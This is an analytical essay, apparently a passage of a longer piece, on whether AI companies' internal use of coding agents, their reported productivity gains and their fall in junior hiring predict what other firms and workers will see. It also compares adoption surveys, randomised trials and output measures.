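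The figures for the previous year depend on memory. People who feel they have improved may remember the past as worse than it was, which would exaggerate the growth. Anyone who had joined Anthropic within the year was also recalling a different job. Asking the same people every few months would solve both problems, but their estimates of current gains could still be wrong. Anthropic cited a trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI helped them.

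Session records don't depend on memory, but they can overstate time savings in other ways. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher collected a month of Claude Code sessions from seven of METR's own technical staff and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The researcher warned that the result probably overstates the total gain, because the sessions leave out everything people do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for tasks that used to fill 40% of someone's week. The sessions would show a twofold speedup, but the whole week's work would take 80% as long as before, a speedup of only 1.25 times. People also tend to do tasks they specialise in, so they would have needed less time without AI than the model estimated for a typical experienced engineer.

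### The 2026 study of jobs at Anthropic

In the later study, Wilmers and colleagues relied much less on what employees said about themselves. They used employment records, logs of AI use, counts of output in several jobs, internal messages, calendars and score sheets from job interviews, along with a staff survey and 17 interviews. Park's detailed Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), explains how they defined their main measures.

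| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hours | Time agents ran in sessions that employees directed, including helper agents, compared with 40 hours a week per employee | 6 for every staff hour in August 2026, and 19 in the research organisation |
| Engineers' output | Commits (saved sets of changes to code) per engineer | 5.1 times the level of December 2025 |
| Quality of code | Share of new code that someone deleted or reversed, mostly within 90 days | No difference between agents' code and people's |
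| Meta-work | Share of sampled sessions about managing agents, such as planning and monitoring their work | Up from 10% to 22% |
| Junior hiring | Junior share of technical hires | Down from 27% to 9% |

Press accounts changed some of these figures. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, says employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents. The 22% is a share of sessions with Claude, so it excludes work done without Claude, such as meetings. The summary also says nearly 30% of earlier hires were junior, whereas the study gives 27%.

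The accounts also disagree about when agents first worked more hours than staff. Bot Mutiny gives May 2026. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives March, but counts agents that ran on their own as well as those that employees directed. The August ratio of six to one covers only agents that employees directed.

Agent hours are also an unreliable measure of how much work gets done. A faster model can do the same work in fewer hours, so the count could fall as AI improves, and an agent that gets stuck adds hours without achieving anything. The count excludes waits of more than 30 minutes. If it includes shorter waits, some of the six hours are idle time, possibly most, because agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person.

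In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about complex systems, was struck by how much of the study was about keeping agents busy, and observed that it contains no discussion of whether busy agents matter to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle employee, so 80% idle time need not be wasteful, but it does limit the gains from faster agents. If an agent works for only 20% of a session, doubling its speed shortens the session by 10%, unless the person uses the time to run more agents. At Anthropic, agents were already held up waiting for staff attention. A firm whose staff have less time to supervise agents could reach that point with far fewer agents.

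The August 2025 survey was out of date within a year, even as a description of Anthropic. Most respondents then thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. A year later, agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Other firms that copy what insiders do now may be adopting practices that insiders will soon abandon.

### Engineers before and after they adopted agents

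The fivefold rise in commits per engineer does not measure the effect of AI, because Anthropic also released better models, hired thousands of people and won many new customers over the same period. Output in other jobs is even harder to interpret, because at a growing company recruiters fill more posts and accounts staff process more invoices whatever tools they use.

To separate agents from growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet done so. They treated an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Code output rose sharply after engineers adopted. The economists used a *two-way fixed-effects* design, which in its simplest form is:

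y(i,t) = a(i) + m(t) + βD(i,t) + e(i,t)

Here y(i,t) is the output of engineer i in month t, a(i) is a fixed amount for each engineer, and m(t) is a fixed amount for each month. D is 1 once the engineer has adopted agents and 0 before, so β is the estimated effect of adopting. The last term, e, is everything else that affects output.

The fixed amount for each engineer rules out the explanation that applied to pencils, that people who used the tool had always differed from those who didn't. An engineer who has always written twice as much code as a colleague therefore does not make agents look better. The fixed amount for each month accounts for anything that affects all engineers equally, such as a company-wide rush before a product launch.

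Anything else that changes for an engineer at about the time they adopt agents can still bias the estimate. Suppose an engineer's output rises from 20 changes a month to 50 after adopting agents, while engineers who haven't adopted go from 15 to 21. The estimated effect of agents is 24 changes a month, which is the adopter's rise of 30 minus the general rise of 6. But if the adopter had also just started a busy project that would have added 14 changes anyway, the true effect is only 10.

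The definition of adoption makes this sort of error more likely, because someone who tries agents now and then will probably reach five sessions in a month when they have a lot of code to write. Data from Microsoft, which also sells AI coding tools, gives some support for this. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of the company's engineers and found that those who were writing more code were more likely to keep using agents. She estimated that adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have without the agents, and the increase lasted throughout her four-month study. Pull requests and commits are different measures, so we can't compare her figure directly with Anthropic's, but it is much smaller than a fivefold rise.

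New recruits create a similar problem. They usually write little code in their first weeks and more once they know the system. At a company that has tripled in size in a year, many of them will have adopted agents while still learning the system, so under this design their normal improvement can look like an effect of AI.

Other errors make the effect look too small. If adopters build tools that help everyone, non-adopters' output rises too, and the design subtracts that rise from the estimated effect. A simple two-way design also compares later adopters with people who have already adopted. If the early adopters are still improving, the later adopters' gains look too small. On balance an overestimate seems more likely, because busy projects and new recruits are so common at a fast-growing software company, but the study can't settle the question. Wilmers and colleagues themselves warned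 that "tool adoption is not random".

Researchers can usefully check whether adopters' output was already rising in the months before they adopted. Choosing at random who gets a tool first is better, and an AI company could easily do this by giving each new agent to some teams a month before the rest.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial that two of the same economists ran outside the company. They recruited researchers who were not yet using coding agents and gave 400 of them access to Claude Code. After six months, the 400 had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Social scientists who had chosen to adopt agents before the trial were already producing more research than those who hadn't, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have made agents look better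 than the trial did.

The trial measured the effect on people who had chosen not to adopt, so it doesn't show that voluntary adopters gained nothing. If people who stand to gain more are more likely to adopt, we would expect a smaller effect on those who hadn't. Six months is also a short time to start a research project and finish a paper.

### Whether the extra code was worth having

Wilmers and colleagues cautioned that "more code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact". To check quality, they compared agent-written code with code the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They measured how much of the code was deleted within 90 days, how much was removed in bug fixes and how often changes were reversed. They also looked for signs of haste, such as notes to fix something later. Agent-written code was no more likely than handwritten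 code to be deleted or reversed.

This careful comparison controls for differences in skill and in the kind of software, but not for which tasks the engineers chose to hand over. In the earlier survey, they preferred to give Claude tasks that were well defined and easy to check, or where quality didn't matter much. If agents got the easier tasks, their code should have lasted longer than people's, so an equal survival rate could mean that the agents' work was lower in quality.

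Bad code can also survive because nobody reads it. The study estimated that engineers and researchers, reading 250 words a minute, would need 424 hours to read everything their agents wrote in a week. Hochstein pointed out that this is more than the 168 hours a week contains. To test quality properly, a company could assign similar tasks at random to agents and people, then have reviewers judge the results without knowing who did which.

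Measuring output by volume tends to exaggerate gains, even when quality holds up, because AI makes it easy to produce more. The clearest example is in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many. OpenAI's lawyers surely did not do 13 times as much legal work. Tokens are a reasonable measure of how intensively people use AI but a very poor measure of what they gain, since they include discarded drafts and text that nobody reads.

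The remedy is to measure something closer to what the company wants, such as finished products or customer problems solved, which usually shows smaller gains. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms and found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but only part of that gain reached the firms' software output. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revising. The social scientists in Anthropic's trial started more projects but did not produce more papers.

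For a company whose main product is AI, the most relevant outcome is how fast its AI improves, and a fivefold rise in commits could speed that up by far less than fivefold. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed to develop a new model. If engineers write code five times as fast, the total time falls by only 24%, because they still have to wait for experiments to run and for people to decide what to try next. The total falls by less if most of the extra code goes into minor improvements.

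An employer that wanted to use Anthropic's commits as a forecast would have to decide whether its own results depend more on how much code it produces or on what happens to that code afterward.

### Fewer juniors at a company that tripled in size

The fall in junior hiring attracted the most attention outside Anthropic. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%, and from 21% of technical staff to 14%. The company tripled in size in a year, so the number of junior engineers may still have grown. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes other figures from the study, including a fall in technical staff from 61% of all employees to 56%. If a company with those shares grew from 1,000 employees to 3,000, its junior technical staff would rise from about 128 to 235.

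The outlook is worse for people applying for their first job. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, so the number of junior hires fell unless technical hiring at least tripled. Technical hiring kept growing, but if it only doubled, Anthropic would have hired a third fewer juniors than before.

Rapid growth can change whom a firm hires even without AI. A company that sets up many teams at once needs people to lead them and has little time to train beginners. Its success may also attract experienced engineers who would not have applied earlier. Both effects would lead the study to overstate AI's part in the decline.

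But growth alone doesn't explain the whole pattern. According to Park's summary, the junior share changed little in non-technical departments, where juniors made up about a quarter of both hires and staff, even though some of those departments, such as sales and finance, were growing faster than the technical ones. 华尔街见闻 also reports that junior numbers grew more slowly in roles where employees used Claude for more complex work. AI therefore probably explains part of the fall, though engineering teams may have needed experienced leaders more than other teams did.

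The best remedy would be to compare Anthropic with companies that grew as fast but used less AI. Wilmers and colleagues made this kind of comparison for revenue and found that Anthropic earned two to four times as much per employee as Google and Meta had at the same age, after adjusting for inflation. We would learn more about AI and hiring from the junior share of those companies' technical hires in their fifth year.

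Managers gave mixed evidence about the cause. In April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI, but a majority said AI had changed the skills they were looking for.

Managers at an AI company may also stop hiring juniors because they expect agents to do the work soon. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark explained the preference for experienced people by saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Such hiring decisions are an early sign of what AI will do if the managers are right, but if they are too optimistic, they will have to hire juniors again, and forecasters who relied on their decisions will have raised a false alarm. Anthropic could test the managers' expectation by comparing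 the results of teams that stopped hiring juniors with those of similar teams that continued, after a year or two.

Other firms may be unable to copy Anthropic's hiring even if their agents are just as good. Hochstein worries that if software firms stop hiring juniors, there will eventually be no senior engineers. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, similarly told the Guardian that the approach was "shortsighted". Anthropic can recruit experienced engineers whom other firms trained, but the whole industry can't do this for long. Experienced engineers would become scarce and expensive, and some firms would find it cheaper to train beginners. A practice that works for one early adopter can therefore fail to spread because it depends on other firms not adopting it.

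### Shares, publicity and outside critics

The study appeared in October 2026, when the Guardian expected that Anthropic might list its shares as early as November. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the newspaper that the study was "written from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares" and objected that no independent auditor had assessed it. Months earlier, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had made the more general point that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary, to attract users and investors.

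A company that wants to impress investors is more likely to publish some results than others, and to publish them when they are most useful, even if the figures are true. Investors would be pleased to hear that Anthropic closes more sales per sales representative and needs fewer employees for its revenue, so the bias is probably towards large gains. A company could guard against this by reporting the same measures on fixed dates every year, even when the results are disappointing or it has no shares to sell.

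Many of the people who supplied the evidence stand to gain from the company's success. The study says that "widespread stock ownership gives employees a strong interest in the company's success", and recommends stock ownership to other employers. Employees who own shares, and who probably joined because they believed in the product, may give AI too much credit in surveys and interviews. They may also persist with agents that other workers would give up on, which would inflate the records of use. Asking outsiders to judge finished work without telling them whether AI helped would remove much of this bias.

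The companies' control over publication is harder to fix. Anthropic released charts and summary figures but no raw data, so other economists can't rerun the comparison of engineers or try a stricter definition of adoption. OpenAI has the same control over its own data. Johnston and colleagues disclose that two outside authors worked as paid contractors for the company, which helps readers judge the study, but readers still can't check it.

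Chen and Stratton had a better arrangement with Jellyfish, a company that sells software for analysing engineering work. Jellyfish supplied their data and could review the paper only to make sure it revealed no confidential information. AI developers could offer outside economists the same terms.

Anthropic has published some results that may reflect poorly on it. Its economists reported that the company's efforts to protect employees did not help the junior staff it no longer hires, and that free access to Claude Code produced no extra papers. These results count against the suspicion that Anthropic publishes only good news. They give less reason to trust the hiring figures, because news that AI can replace junior engineers may help sales, even though it is bad for graduates.

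Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, told the Guardian that he suspects some employers of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. He was speaking about the wider labour market, and Anthropic had less need of such an excuse because it was expanding. But a company that sells AI may still prefer to attribute a change in hiring to AI rather than to a more ordinary cause, such as a shortage of people to train beginners.

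### What only the company can see

Most outside research on AI and jobs relies on job advertisements, CVs and estimates of which tasks AI could do. These sources cover far more of the economy than one company's records, but they can't show what happened inside a team before it changed its hiring.

Anthropic's economists could follow the order of events as postings for junior technical jobs began to fall sharply after December 2025. In January, the teams that used Claude most started to discuss whether they needed fewer juniors, because they could leave more of the coding and debugging to Claude. New models strengthened that view, and by April engineering and research teams had made junior posts a lower priority. One employee said that Claude's help to performance engineers, who make software run faster, had changed what the company was looking for "basically overnight". Outsiders would have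 seen only a drop in advertisements, which a tighter budget could equally have caused.

The economists also used software to classify interview score sheets, which outsiders rarely get, for several thousand people Anthropic had hired since 2024. The share of sheets that mentioned skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15% for technical jobs and from about 7% to 28% for others. In technical jobs, interviewers wrote more about autonomy and judgment and less about expertise in a particular field. A university or training provider could treat these percentages as an early clue about what software firms will want, but an employer can't apply them to its own hiring.

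Independent researchers can get closer to this than they once could. Chen and Stratton's data included code, task lists and calendars, and covered hundreds of firms instead of one. They still could not see how people work with unreleased models, because a developer's own staff are often the only people using them.

AI developers' studies of their own staff would be more useful for forecasting if other employers used the same definitions. Of the 266 engineers in Anthropic's comparison, 192, or 72%, had used agents at least five times in a month. A bank could count its own engineers the same way and record when it reached 72%. With dates from enough banks, hospitals and software firms, researchers could see how long after Anthropic each kind of employer reaches that share, and whether those lags are consistent enough to use in a forecast.

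## Whether AI use elsewhere is following the insiders' path

No one seems to have collected such dates yet. Surveys mostly ask whether people or firms use AI at all. AI companies' records are more detailed but cover only their own customers. Together, these sources allow a rough estimate of how far other people lag behind insiders, but the estimate depends heavily on the measure used.

### One country, many adoption rates

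Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to AI use in "any of its business functions". The share jumped to 17.3%, and it reached 24.6% in the survey that ended on October 4, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

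The log-odds of adoption rose by about 0.5 a year under both wordings. At that rate, going from 10% to 17.3% would have taken about 15 months, so a few new words in the question made American businesses look more than a year further along. The Bureau has since changed the wording again, because an executive order requires it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new wording is therefore the first explanation to check for any jump or dip after October 2026.

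Workers report much more use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 41% of people in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. Gallup found that the share of employees who use AI at work rose from 20% in 2023 to 40% in 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that both figures were still rising towards 50% in 2026, but that a survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues found a fall.

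Some counts of firms are higher still. Ramp, a business payments company, tracks the share of its customers that paid for AI in a given month. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as a share of "all businesses", but Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) points out that it covers only businesses in Ramp's own data. Benaich also discusses a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 36% of respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries whether their firms actively used AI.

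| Survey or data | Who | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | American businesses with employees | Any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% (autumn 2026) |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | American workers | Generative AI for work | 41% (November 2025), since nearing 50% |
| Gallup | American employees | AI at work | 40% (2025), since nearing 50% |
| Ramp | Its American business customers | Paid for AI that month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
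| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | Firm actively uses AI | 69% (published February 2026) |
| McKinsey | Respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | nearly 90% (mid-2026) |

Much of the gap between adoption rates for firms and for workers arises because a large employer counts as only one firm. Suppose nine shops employ ten people each and an insurer employs 910. If only the insurer uses AI, 10% of firms have adopted it, but 91% of workers are employed at a firm that has. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025, and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

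Managers may also not know how much their staff use AI. In the same paper, firms that reported any worker using AI for a task employed 41% of workers. Since not everyone at those firms uses AI, the share of workers who personally use it should be well below 41%. But when workers were surveyed at almost the same time, about 41% said they used it. The two surveys don't cover exactly the same people, and some workers may exaggerate, but the most likely explanation is that many people use AI at work without their employer recording it.

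How often people use AI matters as much as whether they do. The Stanford lab puts American use of generative AI, at work or at home, at 62% in May 2026. Nearly 90% of users said they used it every week and a quarter said they used it every day, which is about 56% and 16% of all people. Among the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two thirds regularly used AI, but on average for only 1.5 hours a week. Engineers at AI companies who work with agents all day are, at most, early examples of the 16% who use AI daily.

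These choices can change the apparent lag by years. The United States reached 20% in 2023 by Gallup's measure, but not until about spring 2026 by the Census measure, even with the broader wording. Ramp's customers have passed 50%, and workers are close to it. If the Census figure keeps rising at its present speed towards a ceiling of 100%, it will reach 50% around the end of 2028.

Firms' plans may be a better guide to AI adoption over the next few months than insiders are. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared what firms expected with what they did six months later. In 2023 they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The Federal Reserve (2026) also found that adoption in mid-2025 matched the plans firms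 had reported at the start of that year.

The reasons early adopters gave for using AI were less helpful, since they did not consistently match later results in their industries. Plans are also a weak guide to the longer term, though executives in seven countries gave the Stanford lab's researchers a hint of how widely AI might eventually spread. Only 4% of firms, on balance, expected to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years.

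### Which firms and places came first

In the Census data, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in autumn 2026, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees and 23.3% of those with fewer than five. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) also reports differences between sectors. In the working paper, adoption among very large firms in information, finance and professional services was already 50% to 60%.

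In autumn 2026, 27.6% of health and social care businesses used AI, which is above the national average, even though sceptics expect regulation and the risk of harm to slow adoption in health care. The figure is compatible with cautious use, because a clinic that uses AI only to write up notes also counts as an adopter.

OpenAI's data on American public companies also show large firms adopting first. The median company with ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees and $2.3 billion in revenue in 2024, compared with 424 employees and $210 million at companies without it. But Chatterji and colleagues found that larger customers used ChatGPT Enterprise less per employee. Some of the companies without it probably used Claude or another product, so the comparison could understate how much AI adopters differ from other companies.

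Total output from ChatGPT Enterprise, measured in tokens, grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and fourfold among firms that had it before that period. Growth sped up in early 2026 in every cohort of firms, from those that had bought the product two years earlier to recent buyers. If each firm had to pass through the same stages at its own pace, the speed-up would have come at different times. Better models or new features probably raised use across all cohorts at once. Firms that start late may therefore wait less than the first firms did.

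Differences between countries are much larger. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with average use per person scores 1. In August 2025 Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. These figures cover only Claude, so they would understate AI use in a country where most people prefer ChatGPT or a Chinese model.

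AI use per person is evening out across American states, but countries have moved slightly further apart. The five states with the most use per person accounted for 30% of the population-adjusted total in August 2025 and 24% in February 2026. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated that use per person would be roughly equal across states within two to five years. Two months later, Anthropic (2026) changed this to five to nine years because the gap was closing more slowly. The estimate is not much use for planning, since it roughly doubled in two months. Among countries, the top 20 went from 45% to 48% of population-adjusted use between November and February.

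The picture is different within one occupation, programming. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated how much of the open-source Python code on the website GitHub was written by AI. They trained a detector on matching examples of code by people and by AI. Most of the human examples were functions (self-contained blocks of code) from 2018, before AI could write good ones. For the AI examples, they had one language model describe each function in English and a second write a new function from the description. Given a random function of each kind, the detector would score the AI's higher about 96% of the time.

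An analysis of 31 million functions from 2019 to 2024 found that, by the end of that period, AI wrote about 30% of new functions by programmers in the United States, 24% in Germany, 23% in France, 22% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. Use rose sharply after big releases such as ChatGPT, and India caught up quickly from 2023 after a slow start. New GitHub users had AI write 41% of their functions, compared with 28% for the most experienced, so greater expertise did not lead to greater use.

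India's Claude score was 0.27, but the share of code its programmers wrote with AI was nearly three quarters of the American share. The comparison mixes different products and dates. Still, it fits the earlier finding that new technologies spread faster between places than between industries. The code figures cover only public Python projects, many Chinese programmers use a different website, and the data end before coding agents became common.

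*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed 5,512 workers in South Korea in mid-2025. It found that 63.5% had ever used generative AI, 51.8% had used it for work, and 37.4% had used it for work in the past week. The measured rate of use therefore varied by 26 percentage points among the same people, depending on the question. The weekly figure is close to Gallup's 40% for American employees that year, which suggests the United States is not unusual among rich countries with heavy AI use. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the world, because South Korea had the fifth-highest Claude score.

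Korean workers in their twenties were 32 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than those in their fifties, with occupation, education and other characteristics held constant. Early-career users at firms with ChatGPT Enterprise sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user. Rogers found no consistent link between age and early adoption, so AI's early adopters may differ from those of older technologies in tending to be young.

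### From questions to agents

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI went from asking AI questions to giving it whole tasks. We can use OpenAI's records to compare its employees directly with its customers, because Johnston and colleagues measured the same things in all three groups in June 2026.

| Measure | OpenAI staff | Users in organisations | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the agent Codex in the past 28 days | almost all | 17.3% | under 1% |
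| Codex's share of text generated by Codex and ChatGPT | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | about 67% | about 64% |

Some customers are moving in the same direction as insiders, but most have not started. The 63.3% comes mainly from the few people who use Codex, because agents generate far more text than a chatbot does, so it doesn't represent a majority of work. Those few are taking on more ambitious tasks. The share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026, though a language model estimated the hours.

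Averages can also make insiders look further ahead than most of them are. The six-to-one ratio of agent hours to staff hours that Wilmers and colleagues reported is one such average. At OpenAI, the median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on one day in June, while employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day. The companies may count hours differently, but a few people running dozens of agents can raise an average a lot.

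Claude's users have followed a less direct path. The share of chats in which people gave Claude a complete task rose from 27% to 39% between the winter of 2024–25 and August 2025. By February 2026, collaborative chats had become slightly more common again. Coding was moving from the chat window to tools such as Claude Code, so the change may not reflect a loss of interest in delegating.

Anthropic (2026) found in June that people delegate more when they use an agent. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. On a five-point scale of autonomy, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 higher than chats on average, and 0.26 higher when both used the same model, Sonnet. The product therefore seems to matter as well as the model, but people who want to delegate are also more likely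 to choose Claude Code.

Claude assigns many of these labels, so small changes are hard to trust. For the August 2025 data, Anthropic's newer model classed 49% of chats as automated, while an older model classed 45% of the same chats that way. A discrepancy of that size is too small to account for the rise of 12 percentage points in delegated chats, but it may account for the later shift back towards collaboration.

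Later users also use AI for different things. In February 2026, people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely to use it for work than newer users, who were more likely to ask about sports scores or party food. The earlier group's success rate on the same kinds of task was also about 3 percentage points higher, perhaps because of practice. But Anthropic can't see people who tried Claude and left, so the remaining early users may be the ones Claude suited best.

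Among American firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Their workers mainly use generative AI for writing, analysing documents and finding information, and two thirds of AI-using firms say they use AI only to help people with tasks. Most of this resembles what insiders did with chatbots before they had good agents. A firm using AI this way in 2026 counts as an adopter in the Census survey but is still far from running a team of agents.

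### How long the lag is

Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI's staff used agents in the second half of 2025 much as staff at other organisations did in June 2026. That suggests a lag of roughly six months to a year. It does not show how long others will take to reach insiders' current level of use, but the lag formula can give a rough estimate for engineers.

In June 2026, the average engineer at an organisation outside OpenAI got 26.8% of their AI-generated text from Codex, up fivefold from about 5.4% at the start of the year. OpenAI's engineers were already above 50% in January. If the ceiling is 100%, the outside engineers' log-odds rose from −2.87 to −1.00 in a little over five months, or by about 4.2 a year. At that rate they would reach 50% in about three more months, which would put them about eight months behind OpenAI's engineers.

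That speed may not last. The Codex apps that OpenAI released early in the year probably caused part of the increase, and keen engineers tend to switch first. Company security rules could also keep some engineers from ever using agents for most of their work. The table shows the total lag behind OpenAI's engineers under other assumptions. The slowest speed, 0.5, is roughly how fast American firms have been adopting AI in the Census survey.

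| Rise in log-odds per year | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 8 months | 10 months | never |
| 2.1 | 11 months | 15 months | never |
| 0.5 | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | never |

Codex generated 26.8% of the AI text produced for the typical engineer at outside organisations, but 88.3% of the text produced for all those engineers combined, because heavy users produce so much of it. Comparing the combined figure with that of the average OpenAI engineer, who passed 90% in March 2026, would make the outside world look only about three months behind, a much shorter lag than the typical engineer's figure implies.

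Even the better comparison covers only engineers who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the past 28 days. It leaves out engineers who use no AI, which makes the lag look too short. It also misses agents made by other companies, so an engineer who writes code with Claude Code and occasionally asks ChatGPT a question would count as not using agents. That makes the lag look too long, and OpenAI's records can't show which error is larger.

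Lawyers are harder to predict than engineers. In June 2026, the average user in a legal team outside OpenAI got 1.9% of their AI-generated text from Codex, about the same share as OpenAI's legal staff in January. At OpenAI, that share rose to about 20% by early April in departments like legal, and then to about 75% within a month. If outside lawyers followed the same path, they would have reached 75% by about October 2026. But OpenAI's lawyers had training sessions, unlimited use and an employer pushing every department to switch. Few law firms offer all three, so four months is closer to the minimum lag than to the likely one.

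## Whether the insiders' output gains and hiring changes appear elsewhere

Lawyers elsewhere could eventually use agents as much as OpenAI's legal staff do but get less out of them, or get just as much and go on hiring as before. To find out whether insiders' results carry over, researchers have to measure output and hiring outside AI companies, and both are hard to measure.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

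METR ran the best-known trial of AI's effect on programmers in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

Coding agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is only of historical interest. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more, because Anthropic's engineers also estimated their own gains. METR's developers thought tasks took 80% as long with AI, but they really took 119% as long, about 1.5 times their estimate. The 50% rise in output that Anthropic's engineers estimated in August 2025 means that each piece of work took two thirds as long. If they had made the same error,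 their true gain would have been almost nothing. They were using better tools and answering a different question, so their error was probably smaller, but nobody knows how much smaller.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
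| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later results are consistent with AI having made no difference. METR considered them unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

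Holding back a few tasks can change a trial's result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save one hour on each of seven tasks and eight hours on each of the other three, or 31 hours out of 100. If the developer submits only the first seven to the trial, the measured saving is 10% instead of 31%.

METR thought its estimates were probably too low because the developers missing from the trial were the keenest users of AI. Those developers are also the most like insiders. Anthropic's survey may have overstated the gains, since enthusiasts had more reason to reply. An ordinary programmer's gain in late 2025 was probably between METR's estimates and Anthropic's.

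METR's estimate of 18% less time per task would let someone do about 22% more in a day. That is close to Savelieva's estimate that Microsoft engineers merged 24% more pull requests with agents, though the two measures are different and METR's figure could easily be wrong by 20 points. Both are far below the fivefold rise in commits per engineer at Anthropic. A trial with current agents would probably find a larger effect than METR did, if enough developers agreed to work without them.

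METR has considered shorter trials with better pay. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would stop developers from picking which tasks to submit, but even more of them would probably refuse to join. Insiders' claims become harder to check as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

### Danish workers' time and pay

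Most people who use AI at work are not programmers. The most thorough study of a wider group is Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, which used surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations in which chatbots seemed likely to be useful, such as software development, marketing, teaching and IT support. The study matched their answers to government records of each person's earnings and hours. On average, chatbot users saved 3% of their working time.

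Users earned more than non-users, but this was already true before ChatGPT's release, so Humlum and Vestergaard compared how each group's earnings changed afterwards. The updated version of their paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), reports no effect on earnings or hours after two years and rules out an average effect on earnings of more than 2%. Among users, 98% said chatbots had not changed their pay.

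Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on earnings or hours among the workers who might have been expected to gain first: early adopters, intensive users and those who reported large gains. In Denmark, at least, a forecaster who studied early adopters' pay to predict other workers' pay would have seen no change.

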